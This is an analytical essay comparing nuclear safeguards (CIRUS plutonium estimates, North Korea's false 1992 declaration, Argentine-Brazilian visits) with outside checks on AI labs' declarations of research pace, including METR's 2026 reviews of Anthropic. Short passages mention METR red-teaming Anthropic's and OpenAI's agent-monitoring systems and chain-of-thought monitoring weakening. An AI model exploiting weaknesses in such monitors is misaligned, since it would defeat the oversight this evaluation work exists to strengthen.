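A nuclear reactor's fuel, its waste and the dust inside the equipment that handles them all carry physical traces of what the reactor has made. A government that lies about its plutonium has to make its declaration consistent with all of these traces, whereas nobody could test the biological declarations this way. Reactor declarations also resemble declarations about the pace of AI research more closely than nuclear tests do, because inspectors start from the operator's own figures.

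### How a research reactor makes bomb material

Research reactors supply neutrons for running physics experiments, testing materials and making medical isotopes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects them to check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. According to the IAEA's *Verifying the Research*, more than 50 countries operate research reactors, while only 30 have nuclear power plants.

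The neutrons also make plutonium. When an atom of uranium-238, the common form of uranium, absorbs a neutron, it decays in two steps into plutonium-239, which can fuel a bomb. The operator then has to dissolve the used fuel and separate the plutonium chemically, a process called reprocessing.

Canada supplied India with CIRUS, a 40-megawatt reactor near Mumbai, and the United States supplied its heavy water, both for peaceful purposes only. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, CIRUS nevertheless produced the plutonium for India's 1974 nuclear test and for much of its later weapons stockpile. IAEA inspections did not exist when Canada sold the reactor, and India never placed it under them.

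Anyone who knows a reactor's power and how long it ran can estimate its plutonium. Producing a megawatt-day of heat (one megawatt for one day) means splitting about a gram of uranium, and the spare neutrons turn almost as much uranium into plutonium. For fuel that the operator removes early, to get weapons-grade plutonium, the yield is about 0.9 grams per megawatt-day. The yearly output in kilograms is therefore

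*P* × *D* × 0.9 / 1,000,

where *P* is the thermal power in megawatts and *D* is the equivalent number of days at full power. A 40-megawatt reactor that never stopped would make 40 × 365 × 0.9 / 1,000, or 13.1 kilograms. Rajaraman (2008), in *Estimates of India’s Fissile Material Stocks*, assumed that CIRUS usually ran at 70% of capacity, which gives 9.2 kilograms.

*North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) used the same constant for a different type of reactor and put its variation at up to 10%. With that variation, CIRUS would produce between 8.3 and 10.1 kilograms of plutonium a year. The constant does not apply to fuel that stays in a reactor much longer, because some of the plutonium also splits. Rajaraman used 0.55 grams per megawatt-day for India's power reactors.

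Inspectors treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as a "significant quantity". The IAEA defines this as roughly the amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". CIRUS could make that much in 222 days at full power. A 25-megawatt reactor would need almost a year, so the IAEA applies extra checks to research reactors above that power.

A state could probably build a bomb with less than the IAEA's "significant quantity". Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms. If the IAEA adopted that figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it is already short of money.

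India publishes nothing about its plutonium stocks, so Rajaraman had to estimate them from the reactors' power and operating time. CIRUS and a larger reactor, Dhruva, had produced about 779 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium by 2008 if they mostly ran at 70% of capacity, but only about 570 kilograms if they averaged 50%. Outsiders know the power of both reactors fairly well but are much less sure how many days the reactors ran, which is the kind of figure a declaration could supply.

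### How inspectors test an account

Inspectors begin by calculating how much material a site should have. They add whatever the site has received or produced to the opening stock, then subtract whatever it has shipped or lost. The result should match what they find. If a site starts the year with 20 kilograms of plutonium in its used fuel, produces 9 and ships 5, it should have 24. If inspectors find only 22, either someone has removed 2 kilograms or one of the figures is wrong.

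A cheating operator can avoid a gap in the account by reporting production of 7 kilograms instead of 9 and hiding the other 2. The account then balances, so inspectors also need evidence of production from outside the operator's books. *Safeguards at research reactors*, by Zuccaro-Labellarte and Fagerholm, describes the main checks, and the IAEA's glossary lists ways to defeat them.

| Check | What inspectors learn | What a cheat would have to do |
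|---|---|---|
| Design information, which they re-examine at least yearly | Where fuel can enter, leave or sit near the core | Conceal rooms or changes to the plant on every visit |
| Operating records | How long the reactor ran and at what power | Falsify every related record consistently |
| Counts and radiation measurements of fuel | Whether the declared fuel is present and genuine | Borrow fuel from another site or make convincing dummies |
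| Seals, cameras and power monitors | Whether anything moved or ran between visits | Tamper with them without leaving signs |
| Swipe samples from surfaces | Whether anyone has handled plutonium there | Remove microscopic traces |

Suppose a 40-megawatt reactor runs at full power for 300 days but its operator declares 200. The reactor has made 10.8 kilograms of plutonium, but the declaration accounts for only 7.2. The operator must explain why the power monitor recorded 300 days of heat, and why the reactor either used more fresh fuel or irradiated its fuel more heavily than 200 days of operation would. If the operator changed the fuel records to match the declaration, they would conflict with the camera footage and the fuel itself.

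If five independent checks each had a 30% chance of exposing this lie, the chance that at least one would expose it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Real checks are less independent, because an operator can prepare for several of them before an announced visit. Unannounced inspections reduce that problem.

Safeguards, the IAEA's system of accounts and inspections, are weaker against small or undeclared production. When Zuccaro-Labellarte and Fagerholm wrote in 1996, inspectors visited many research reactors only once a year and could easily miss 2 kilograms of plutonium. Swipe samples made undeclared work easier to discover but did not show how much plutonium it had produced. *New safeguards tools for research reactors* observes that most past safeguards violations involved research reactors and inspectors often discovered the misuse years later. The United States, France and Britain were worried enough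 to begin a joint study, *Strengthening IAEA Safeguards for Research Reactors* (2016), which cites violations in half a dozen countries.

### North Korea's declaration

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985, promising not to make nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA inspections. It had 18 months to bring an inspection agreement into force but did so only in April 1992, nearly five years late (Fischer 1997, *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*). By then its 25-megawatt reactor at Yongbyon had been operating for about six years.

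The declaration North Korea submitted on 4 May was surprisingly open about its buildings. It listed a fuel factory, two much larger reactors under construction and a "Radiochemical Laboratory", which was really a reprocessing plant. North Korea said it had used this plant only once, in 1990, to reprocess a few damaged fuel rods. It said the rods contained about 130 grams of plutonium and that it had recovered about 90 grams, far too little for a bomb.

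Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste, and they wiped surfaces inside the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where workers handle purified plutonium. By July the results had begun to contradict the declaration.

The first contradiction was about dates. Reprocessing removes americium-241 from plutonium, but more forms afterwards as plutonium-241 decays, with a half-life of about 14 years. The ratio of the two therefore indicates how long ago the plutonium was reprocessed. For every 100 remaining atoms of plutonium-241, there should be about 5 americium atoms after one year, 10 after two years and 16 after three. According to Albright, the glove-box samples pointed to separate batches in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

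The plutonium also did not match the waste. If both had come from the same rods, they would have had the same proportions of plutonium-239, 240 and 241. The proportion of plutonium-240 differed, which implied that North Korea had reprocessed other fuel too. The proportions also showed that the fuel had spent longer in the reactor, or nearer its centre, than North Korea claimed, so it would have contained more plutonium.

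North Korea replied that old waste from a 1975 experiment had mixed with the new, and that the IAEA had misjudged how unevenly the reactor irradiated its fuel. Some American and IAEA officials thought this could explain some of the discrepancies, but not the glove-box measurements. North Korea provided few operating records to support its version.

The samples showed that the declaration was false but not how much plutonium was missing. It might be a few tens of grams if it came from a small Soviet-supplied research reactor, or several kilograms if it came from the Yongbyon reactor. American intelligence knew that the Yongbyon reactor had shut down for about 70 days in 1989, long enough to remove at least half of its fuel. Albright calculated that 25 to 50 tonnes of this fuel would contain 7 to 14 kilograms of plutonium, and thought North Korea might have separated 6 to 13 kilograms. He warned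 that such estimates could be too high, because nobody wanted to underestimate the stockpile.

More waste might have settled the question, and American satellite photographs suggested where to find it. One apparent waste site was now buried under earth and landscaping. At another, workers had piled soil around the lower floor of a two-storey building so that the building appeared to have only one storey. IAEA officials had visited this building in September 1992 without realising it had a basement.

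North Korea had invited IAEA inspectors to visit any site they liked, but it refused when they asked to return and take samples. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), North Korea objected that the sites were military and that the request relied on information from a third party. The IAEA answered that military status did not exempt a site from inspection.

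### Discovery without compliance

On 25 February 1993 the IAEA's board called for access and asked for a report within a month. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. On 1 April the board found North Korea in breach and reported it to the UN Security Council, which voted in May to "invite" the country to comply. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect, but kept obstructing inspections.

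North Korea also destroyed much of the remaining evidence. In 1994 the IAEA wanted to take a few hundred fuel rods from known positions in the Yongbyon reactor. Measuring them would have helped show whether this was the original fuel, as North Korea claimed, or a replacement for fuel it had secretly removed. In May, North Korea began unloading the reactor without the agency's measures in place. It had told inspectors the job would take two months, but with a second unloading machine it finished in less than one. It then offered samples from the storage pond, but nobody could any longer tell where in the reactor each rod had been.

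The IAEA cut off technical aid worth about $250,000 a year, and North Korea quit the agency. The United States pressed for sanctions, which North Korea said would mean war. After former president Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang to mediate, the two governments signed an agreement in October 1994. North Korea would freeze and eventually dismantle its plutonium programme. In return, it would receive fuel oil and two modern reactors, at a cost of about $4 billion to an American-led consortium. The IAEA would have to wait at least five years to see the suspected waste sites.

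In terms of the earlier comparison between *qL* and *G*, inspections had made the chance of detection, *q*, high, but the penalty, *L*, was small. Critics in Washington complained that the agreement rewarded North Korea for stopping something it should never have started. Fischer's account is more sympathetic, since the United States could tolerate doubt about past plutonium but not continued production. The IAEA's finding did not secure access, but it added to the pressure that produced the freeze.

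The dispute over quantities continued after the agreement ended. In 2008, two years after its first nuclear test, North Korea declared that it had separated 30.8 kilograms of plutonium. NTI reported that this was significantly below earlier American estimates.

The IAEA changed its methods after this case and the discovery that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from its inspectors. Inspectors had mainly checked whether a declaration was correct, meaning the listed material was where the state said it was. They began to put more effort into checking whether it was complete. In 1997 the agency adopted a model agreement that states could sign to give it more information and access.

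### Visits between Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil started with visits and added inspections later. In the early 1980s both had sensitive nuclear plants that were not under international inspection, and both rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory. They had also competed for influence in South America since colonial times.

The military rulers of Argentina and Brazil signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980, after settling a dispute over the Paraná River. Argentina also told Brazil privately that it could enrich uranium, a process that can produce reactor fuel or bomb material, before announcing this publicly in 1983. But suspicion remained. The Wilson Center's *Resolving the Dilemma of Nuclear Mistrust* describes a Brazilian military aircraft that left its route in October 1985 to fly twice over Argentina's enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu.

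The two countries' new civilian presidents, Raúl Alfonsín of Argentina and José Sarney of Brazil, met the following month. Argentina proposed mutual inspections, but Brazil agreed only to a joint working group. In July 1987 Alfonsín took Sarney to see Pilcaniyeu. That September, Sarney sent an envoy to tell Alfonsín about Brazil's own success with enrichment before Brazil announced it. Alfonsín visited Brazil's enrichment plant in April 1988, and Sarney toured an Argentine reprocessing site that November. Technical advisers accompanied the presidents on these visits. The working group became a permanent committee that met every 120 days.

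None of this amounted to inspection. Carasales, an Argentine ambassador, notes in *The Argentine-Brazilian Nuclear Rapprochement* (1995) that the words "inspection" and "control" did not appear in the two countries' joint documents until 1989. Carasales argued that the visits built confidence between the governments but did not satisfy other countries, which suspected that the two states were using their friendship to hide things together. Those countries could not see what the presidents had seen.

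The next two presidents, Carlos Menem and Fernando Collor, agreed in November 1990 to a common system of accounting and reciprocal inspections. A treaty in July 1991 banned nuclear weapons in both countries and set up a joint agency, ABACC, to run the system. In December the two governments, ABACC and the IAEA signed an agreement that brought in international inspectors. Argentina and Brazil had now accepted almost the same obligations as those in the treaty they had rejected.

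### How much did the visits achieve?

The visits may have been effective partly because neither country was very afraid of the other. Drawing on newly released documents and interviews, Spektor (2015), in *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina*, found plenty of suspicion but little sign that either government feared a bomb from its neighbour enough to race for one. Earlier scholars had argued that each country developed nuclear technology as insurance against the other. The University of Birmingham's *Workshop on The Origins of Argentina Brazil Nuclear Cooperation* (2012) similarly concluded that the countries' political rivalry never became a nuclear one.

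Brazil's conduct at Cachimbo, an air force site in the Amazon, supports this view. In August 1986 a newspaper revealed shafts there, apparently dug for a nuclear test. The Brazilian government denied that purpose until 1990, throughout the presidential visits. Argentina knew about the site but continued the talks. It would have found this much harder to overlook if it had seriously expected a Brazilian bomb. Argentine officials also knew that Brazil's secret programme was small and divided among rival armed services, and scientists from both countries had trained together abroad.

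Democratisation helped, but it cannot explain how the cooperation began, because generals signed the 1980 agreement. They wanted a common defence against American pressure to restrict their nuclear programmes. Civilian rule probably mattered more for what followed. Alfonsín and Sarney used the visits to show their own armed forces that civilians were in charge, and neither country could afford expensive programmes with little military purpose.

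The Wilson Center's *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* gives more credit to personal diplomacy and presents the case as evidence that meetings between leaders can build trust even between nuclear rivals. The meetings do seem to have made it easier to extend cooperation, which continued after both presidents left office. But if there was no nuclear rivalry to overcome, the case is weak evidence about what meetings could do for labs that believe they are in a race. The visits and inspections are probably a better explanation for the two countries' eventual treaty than for neither having built a bomb.

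### Why ideas do not balance

To copy material accounting, an AI lab would need something countable that it could not easily create or move without recording it. Compute is again the closest candidate, since a chip can run for at most 24 hours a day. The lab would also need a reliable way to estimate progress from the count, evidence that it could not edit, and outsiders with the right to ask about anything missing from the account.

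Converting compute into research progress is the hardest part. A megawatt-day of reactor operation yields about the same amount of plutonium each time, but a thousand hours of chip time might produce nothing or a major discovery. A more efficient training method would also make the old conversion rate wrong, as differences in rock did for seismic estimates of nuclear test yields, even if the declared compute still matched the records.

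Ideas are also hard to trace. Moving 2 kilograms of plutonium to a secret plant leaves the declared plant 2 kilograms short, but when a lab passes a training method to a secret team, the declared team still has it, so nothing is missing. New ideas can arrive in a published paper or with a new employee, with no delivery for an assessor to record. No agreed amount of insight corresponds to 8 kilograms of plutonium, because a minor trick may become important only when combined with another.

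An assessor could still compare a lab's code history, agent logs and spending on compute, and a false account would have to fit all of them. But the lab keeps most of those records and could alter them together, whereas North Korea could not change how fast plutonium-241 decays.

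## What happened when outsiders checked a lab's own account?

Anthropic has published two risk reports in 2026, in February and August, each with a section on automated AI research. These sections are the closest thing to a pace declaration that outsiders have checked in any depth. METR reviewed both and, in November, published its own estimate of how fast Anthropic's models are improving. It found no plain falsehoods, but it found the first report's conclusion poorly supported, and the second report's public wording hid how close Anthropic was to a threshold it had set for itself.

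### The February report

The February report concluded that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Part of the evidence was a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR published its review on 8 May and said the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

Much of the criticism concerned the survey. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions. Its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to surveys like this. Anthropic's summary had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. In a hypothetical survey of 20 people, that mistake alone would move the result by five percentage points.

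METR also thought the report had not properly considered the danger that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it. A lab whose research was moving three times as fast as before, with people still choosing the experiments, could honestly have said that its models had not automated research.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone, but by May its own tests had indicated that the model could not automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it could. Some of this reassurance came from waiting, which a rival cannot do if it has to decide immediately whether to slow down.

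The review led Anthropic to revise its report, and METR reviewed the revised version too. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR pointed out that the report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company, but it did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

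### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its second report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* noted that the report disclosed an internal system called Model 2, which the company had no plans to release. On automated research, Anthropic said AI was making its work significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the amount of new information, but on the presumption that Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it."

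METR could test that presumption because it had the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the private and public versions. In the private one, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and said this was more likely to be too high than too low. It then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR used one leading indicator from this version to calculate an acceleration factor of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

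The public sentence was true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it would also have been true if the figure had been 1.2. A rival who guessed 1.5, the middle of the possible range, would have underestimated Anthropic's pace by about a quarter. Secrecy is a poor excuse for the vagueness, because Anthropic let METR publish the 1.97 in November, and a rounded figure in August would hardly have revealed a training method.

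Anthropic's safety policy uses a factor of 2 as a warning threshold. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the July version of the policy sets two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect its models to be improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research, and it must be plausible that the cause is automation rather than growth in compute or other inputs.

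METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors in its share sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence, concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already met it.

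Such disagreements are likely when the estimate is this close to the threshold. With any realistic margin of error, an estimate of 1.97 means the true value could be on either side of 2, so a lab can choose the side that suits it unless the rule says how to treat the uncertainty. The words "or expect" in Anthropic's policy partly address this, because the company does not have to wait for proof. A clearer rule would name the figure that counts, such as the central estimate or the upper end of the range.

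METR's review of the August report appeared on 5 November, 16 weeks after the end of the period the report covered. If Anthropic was then progressing at twice its old pace, it made as much progress in those 16 weeks as it would previously have made in more than seven months.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR carried out its larger assessment between 12 August and 29 October. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of Claude, mostly for analysing data.

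Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, and the training compute used in each area. METR also saw headcount and usage data, staff surveys, the company's analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model. According to Brinsa, this was more than METR had expected. METR worked from records and interviews; it did not test the unreleased models itself and had not asked to.

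METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. AP (2026) summarised this by saying that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That summary leaves out the limit to well-specified tasks, which matters because METR was unsure how far the result applied to messier work.

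### Where the 1.9 came from

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. For unreleased models, it used the date most Anthropic employees got access, which put them on the same timeline as the models the public knew about. By this measure, scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

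*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws a series of graphs and puts Anthropic's recent trend at 29 points a year. That is 1.9 times the earlier rate, which works out to about 15 points a year, so Anthropic gained in one year roughly what had previously taken two.

Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could explain the scores by a single jump when Mythos arrived, with no lasting change in pace. Anthropic had published an estimate of about 1.7 with an earlier model, and newer internal models raised this to 1.9. A rival that watched only launches would therefore have lacked the strongest evidence of acceleration.

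The confidence interval covers only the error within one way of analysing the scores. Across other reasonable choices, METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. The choice of curve alone can make a large difference. Suppose scores rose 29 points in the past year, up from 15 points a year previously, but 5 of the 29 came from a one-off jump. The underlying growth would then be 24 points, or 1.6 times the old rate instead of 1.9. dprkay found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate fitted the data quite well. dprkay also suspected that some of the unreleased models were versions of public ones. If so, the graph contains fewer independent observations than it seems to.

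When METR added other developers' models, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR offered two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would make the later speedup look larger than it was. Or other labs may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case the 1.9 from Anthropic's models alone is the better estimate. The published data are not enough to tell which is right.

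All these figures have two further problems. Anthropic's models now score so high on many of the benchmarks that fewer tests can distinguish between them. The company's progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make any later speedup look larger.

According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, whose models of research speed appear in much of this debate, had predicted a speedup factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

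### How much of the acceleration was AI?

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. On the simplest reading, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase over Anthropic's old rate of progress, so without AI the rate would be about 1.2 times the old one.

The guess rests partly on METR's confidence that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. METR thought that other factors unrelated to AI had probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025, but that they mattered less by October 2026. Cotra writes that Anthropic redacted the rest of the reasoning.

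Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80%. The compute that trains a finished model is separate from the compute that researchers use to test ideas, and a lab whose researchers suddenly work faster has a strong reason to buy more of the second kind. Tadepalli uses a model of Greenblatt's in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

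*L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45,

where *L* is research labour, from people or AI, and *C* is research compute. If both double, progress doubles. If labour alone doubles, progress rises by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46, which is less than half of the gain. Tadepalli reaches a similar result for Anthropic, with AI's share below 50%.

Some of this dispute is about what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers faster, it is reasonable to credit AI with the whole gain. But anyone who wants to slow research down still needs to separate the effect of AI from the effect of compute. On METR's view, they would most obviously limit what AI may do in the research, while on Tadepalli's calculation they would do better to limit research compute.

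Cotra approached the same question from the other direction, asking how much faster researchers would have to work for overall progress to double. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Good ideas also become harder to find, so Cotra's final estimate was about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelvefold from internal models. The match is encouraging but weak evidence, because people judge their own speed badly.

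METR found that models could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on their own, though researchers described "signs of life". Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This may be the assessment's most important finding for a rival, but Anthropic's redactions include the details behind it.

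### Who controlled the evidence

METR chose its methods and reached its own conclusions. But Anthropic could decline individual requests and redact anything that was not already public. METR disclosed at the top of its assessment that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

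METR could at least say that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. The redacted material included important intermediate measurements, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some of it was hard even to describe without revealing confidential information. METR acknowledged that the public therefore had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. This is a weakness because METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second team might have read it differently.

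Halfway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between improving capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so the cancellation is not evidence that the figures were bad. But in September Anthropic had called compute allocation one of the easiest inputs to verify, and a rival would want to know why it dropped that check.

METR has reason to be careful, noting that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Labs have some reason for caution too, as METR has reported two security incidents this year, one of which involved a stolen key for using public models. METR believes that nobody reached sensitive information.

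Earlier reviews had led to far less redaction, largely because METR had seen less. For a review in October 2025, METR (2025) read both the redacted and unredacted drafts of an Anthropic report on sabotage by its models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked under stricter terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review, but they relied solely on the company's internal report and Anthropic redacted nothing. In November METR had better formal terms and much deeper access, but published less of its best evidence. This is the trade-off Coe and Vaynman described for arms inspections, since the records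 that would best reassure a rival would also help it most.

Some of METR's staff want outside evaluators to publish much more. Cotra (2026) argued in September, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that scientists should be able to read an evaluator's evidence and reach their own conclusions, and that this would also expose evaluators who were too friendly to a lab. Cotra added that competing labs mainly learn about one another's safety work from public documents, because sharing it privately is socially and legally difficult. But publishing research methods would also help rivals learn about capabilities, so Anthropic's objection has some force. The objection is weaker for ratios and ranges, from which a rival can learn a lab's pace but not its methods.

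### Newer terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Two weeks before the assessment ended, Anthropic announced a closer arrangement with METR. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, six METR staff now have company hardware, workspace, and access to almost the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's risk team. In its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

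| | METR's assessment of Anthropic | Anthropic's October arrangement | OpenAI's November agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors | METR, about 2.5 full-time staff | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Data and interviews, with Anthropic free to decline requests | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Lab's power over publication | Can redact anything not public | No veto, but can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

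Anthropic's arrangement gives one assessor broad access, while its other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish. OpenAI's arrangement divides the work among four assessors. Four assessors are harder to capture than one, and they could disagree in public. But if each sees only its own part of the company, none may be able to estimate the overall pace of research. An agreed scope also lets a lab leave a question out at the start, when outsiders are less likely to notice than if it drops the question halfway through.

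The comparison with banks makes both arrangements look better than they are, because a bank cannot ask its examiner to leave, whereas both labs chose to admit their assessors. The word "narrow" is also untested as a limit on redaction. The next assessment of Anthropic's pace will show whether the company still removes most of the evidence that METR finds most informative.

A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents. Later that year, in October, METR and Redwood Research reported a similar exercise at OpenAI. Both exercises found new weaknesses, and neither lab would have learned as much from its own staff alone. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its working systems, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this.

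### Staff who talk to assessors

Even an assessor working on site depends on employees to explain the records and point out what is missing. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press gave both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

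The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and reported being told that the problem was how it was done. In a letter, the researchers said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts who is right. A lab has to be able to punish someone who leaks a training method, and an employee may break a confidentiality rule while telling an assessor something important. But the effect on other employees is much the same either way. Someone who notices a misleading figure in a pace declaration now has to consider whether reporting it to METR could lead to their dismissal. An employee who is unsure will probably say nothing, which makes a false declaration less likely to be caught.

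OpenAI made METR one of its embedded assessors about five weeks later, so it evidently did not object to METR itself. Conversations with an assessor are useful evidence only if staff have written rules on what they may discuss and the assessor can choose whom to interview without a manager's approval. Someone outside the lab should also review any dismissal involving contact with an assessor. Otherwise the lab alone decides whether an employee leaked a secret or corrected the lab's account.

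## Could rivals pace themselves by one shared number?

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models back to GPT-3.5 and proposed that labs agree on limits tied to it. Twelve days later Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published Anthropic's own figures and explained why loss alone would make a poor limit. This is the closest two rival labs have come to exchanging declarations about their pace. Both companies voluntarily released figures that labs had kept secret.

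### What the loss measures

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of text. To test it, a lab takes text that the model has not seen and looks up the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate": given the first three words, how likely did the model think "chocolate" was? The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities,

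loss = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ),

where *N* is the number of tokens. If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.30, and the loss is 1.46. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a loss of 0.

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so the two carry the same information. A loss of 2.0 gives a perplexity of 7.4, meaning the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among 7.4 equally likely tokens. A loss of 1.9 gives 6.7.

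Low loss matters because predicting the next line of a program or proof requires some understanding of what it is doing. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that models with the same loss did about equally well on later tasks, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on. But those models used the same training corpus and the same way of splitting text into tokens, which rival labs' models do not.

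### Pachocki's limits

OpenAI measured its models on a sample of its own internal code. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists the main values, and the table adds the perplexities they imply.

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.5 | Usable chains of thought |
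| Current models | Below 0.80 | Below 2.2 | Large gains in hacking and mathematics |
| A newer model | About 0.76 | 2.1 | Solutions to open mathematical problems |
| None yet | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown, but probably transformative |

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that loss should inform shared safety standards. Loss has stayed on one scale for years, while benchmarks go out of date as models master them. Under the proposal, each lab would commit not to go below an agreed limit, set by loss and other measurements, until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a named milestone. One example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which OpenAI can rely on less and less. The labs would then move to the next limit.

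The urgency comes from mathematics, where solutions to long-open problems began appearing one after another in a single Slack thread soon after OpenAI switched to the model at about 0.76. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in AI research itself as early as 2027, and doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would keep up. But nobody knows what a model at 0.70 could do. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. A limit at 0.70 would be a precaution against an unknown danger, so any exact figure would be somewhat arbitrary.

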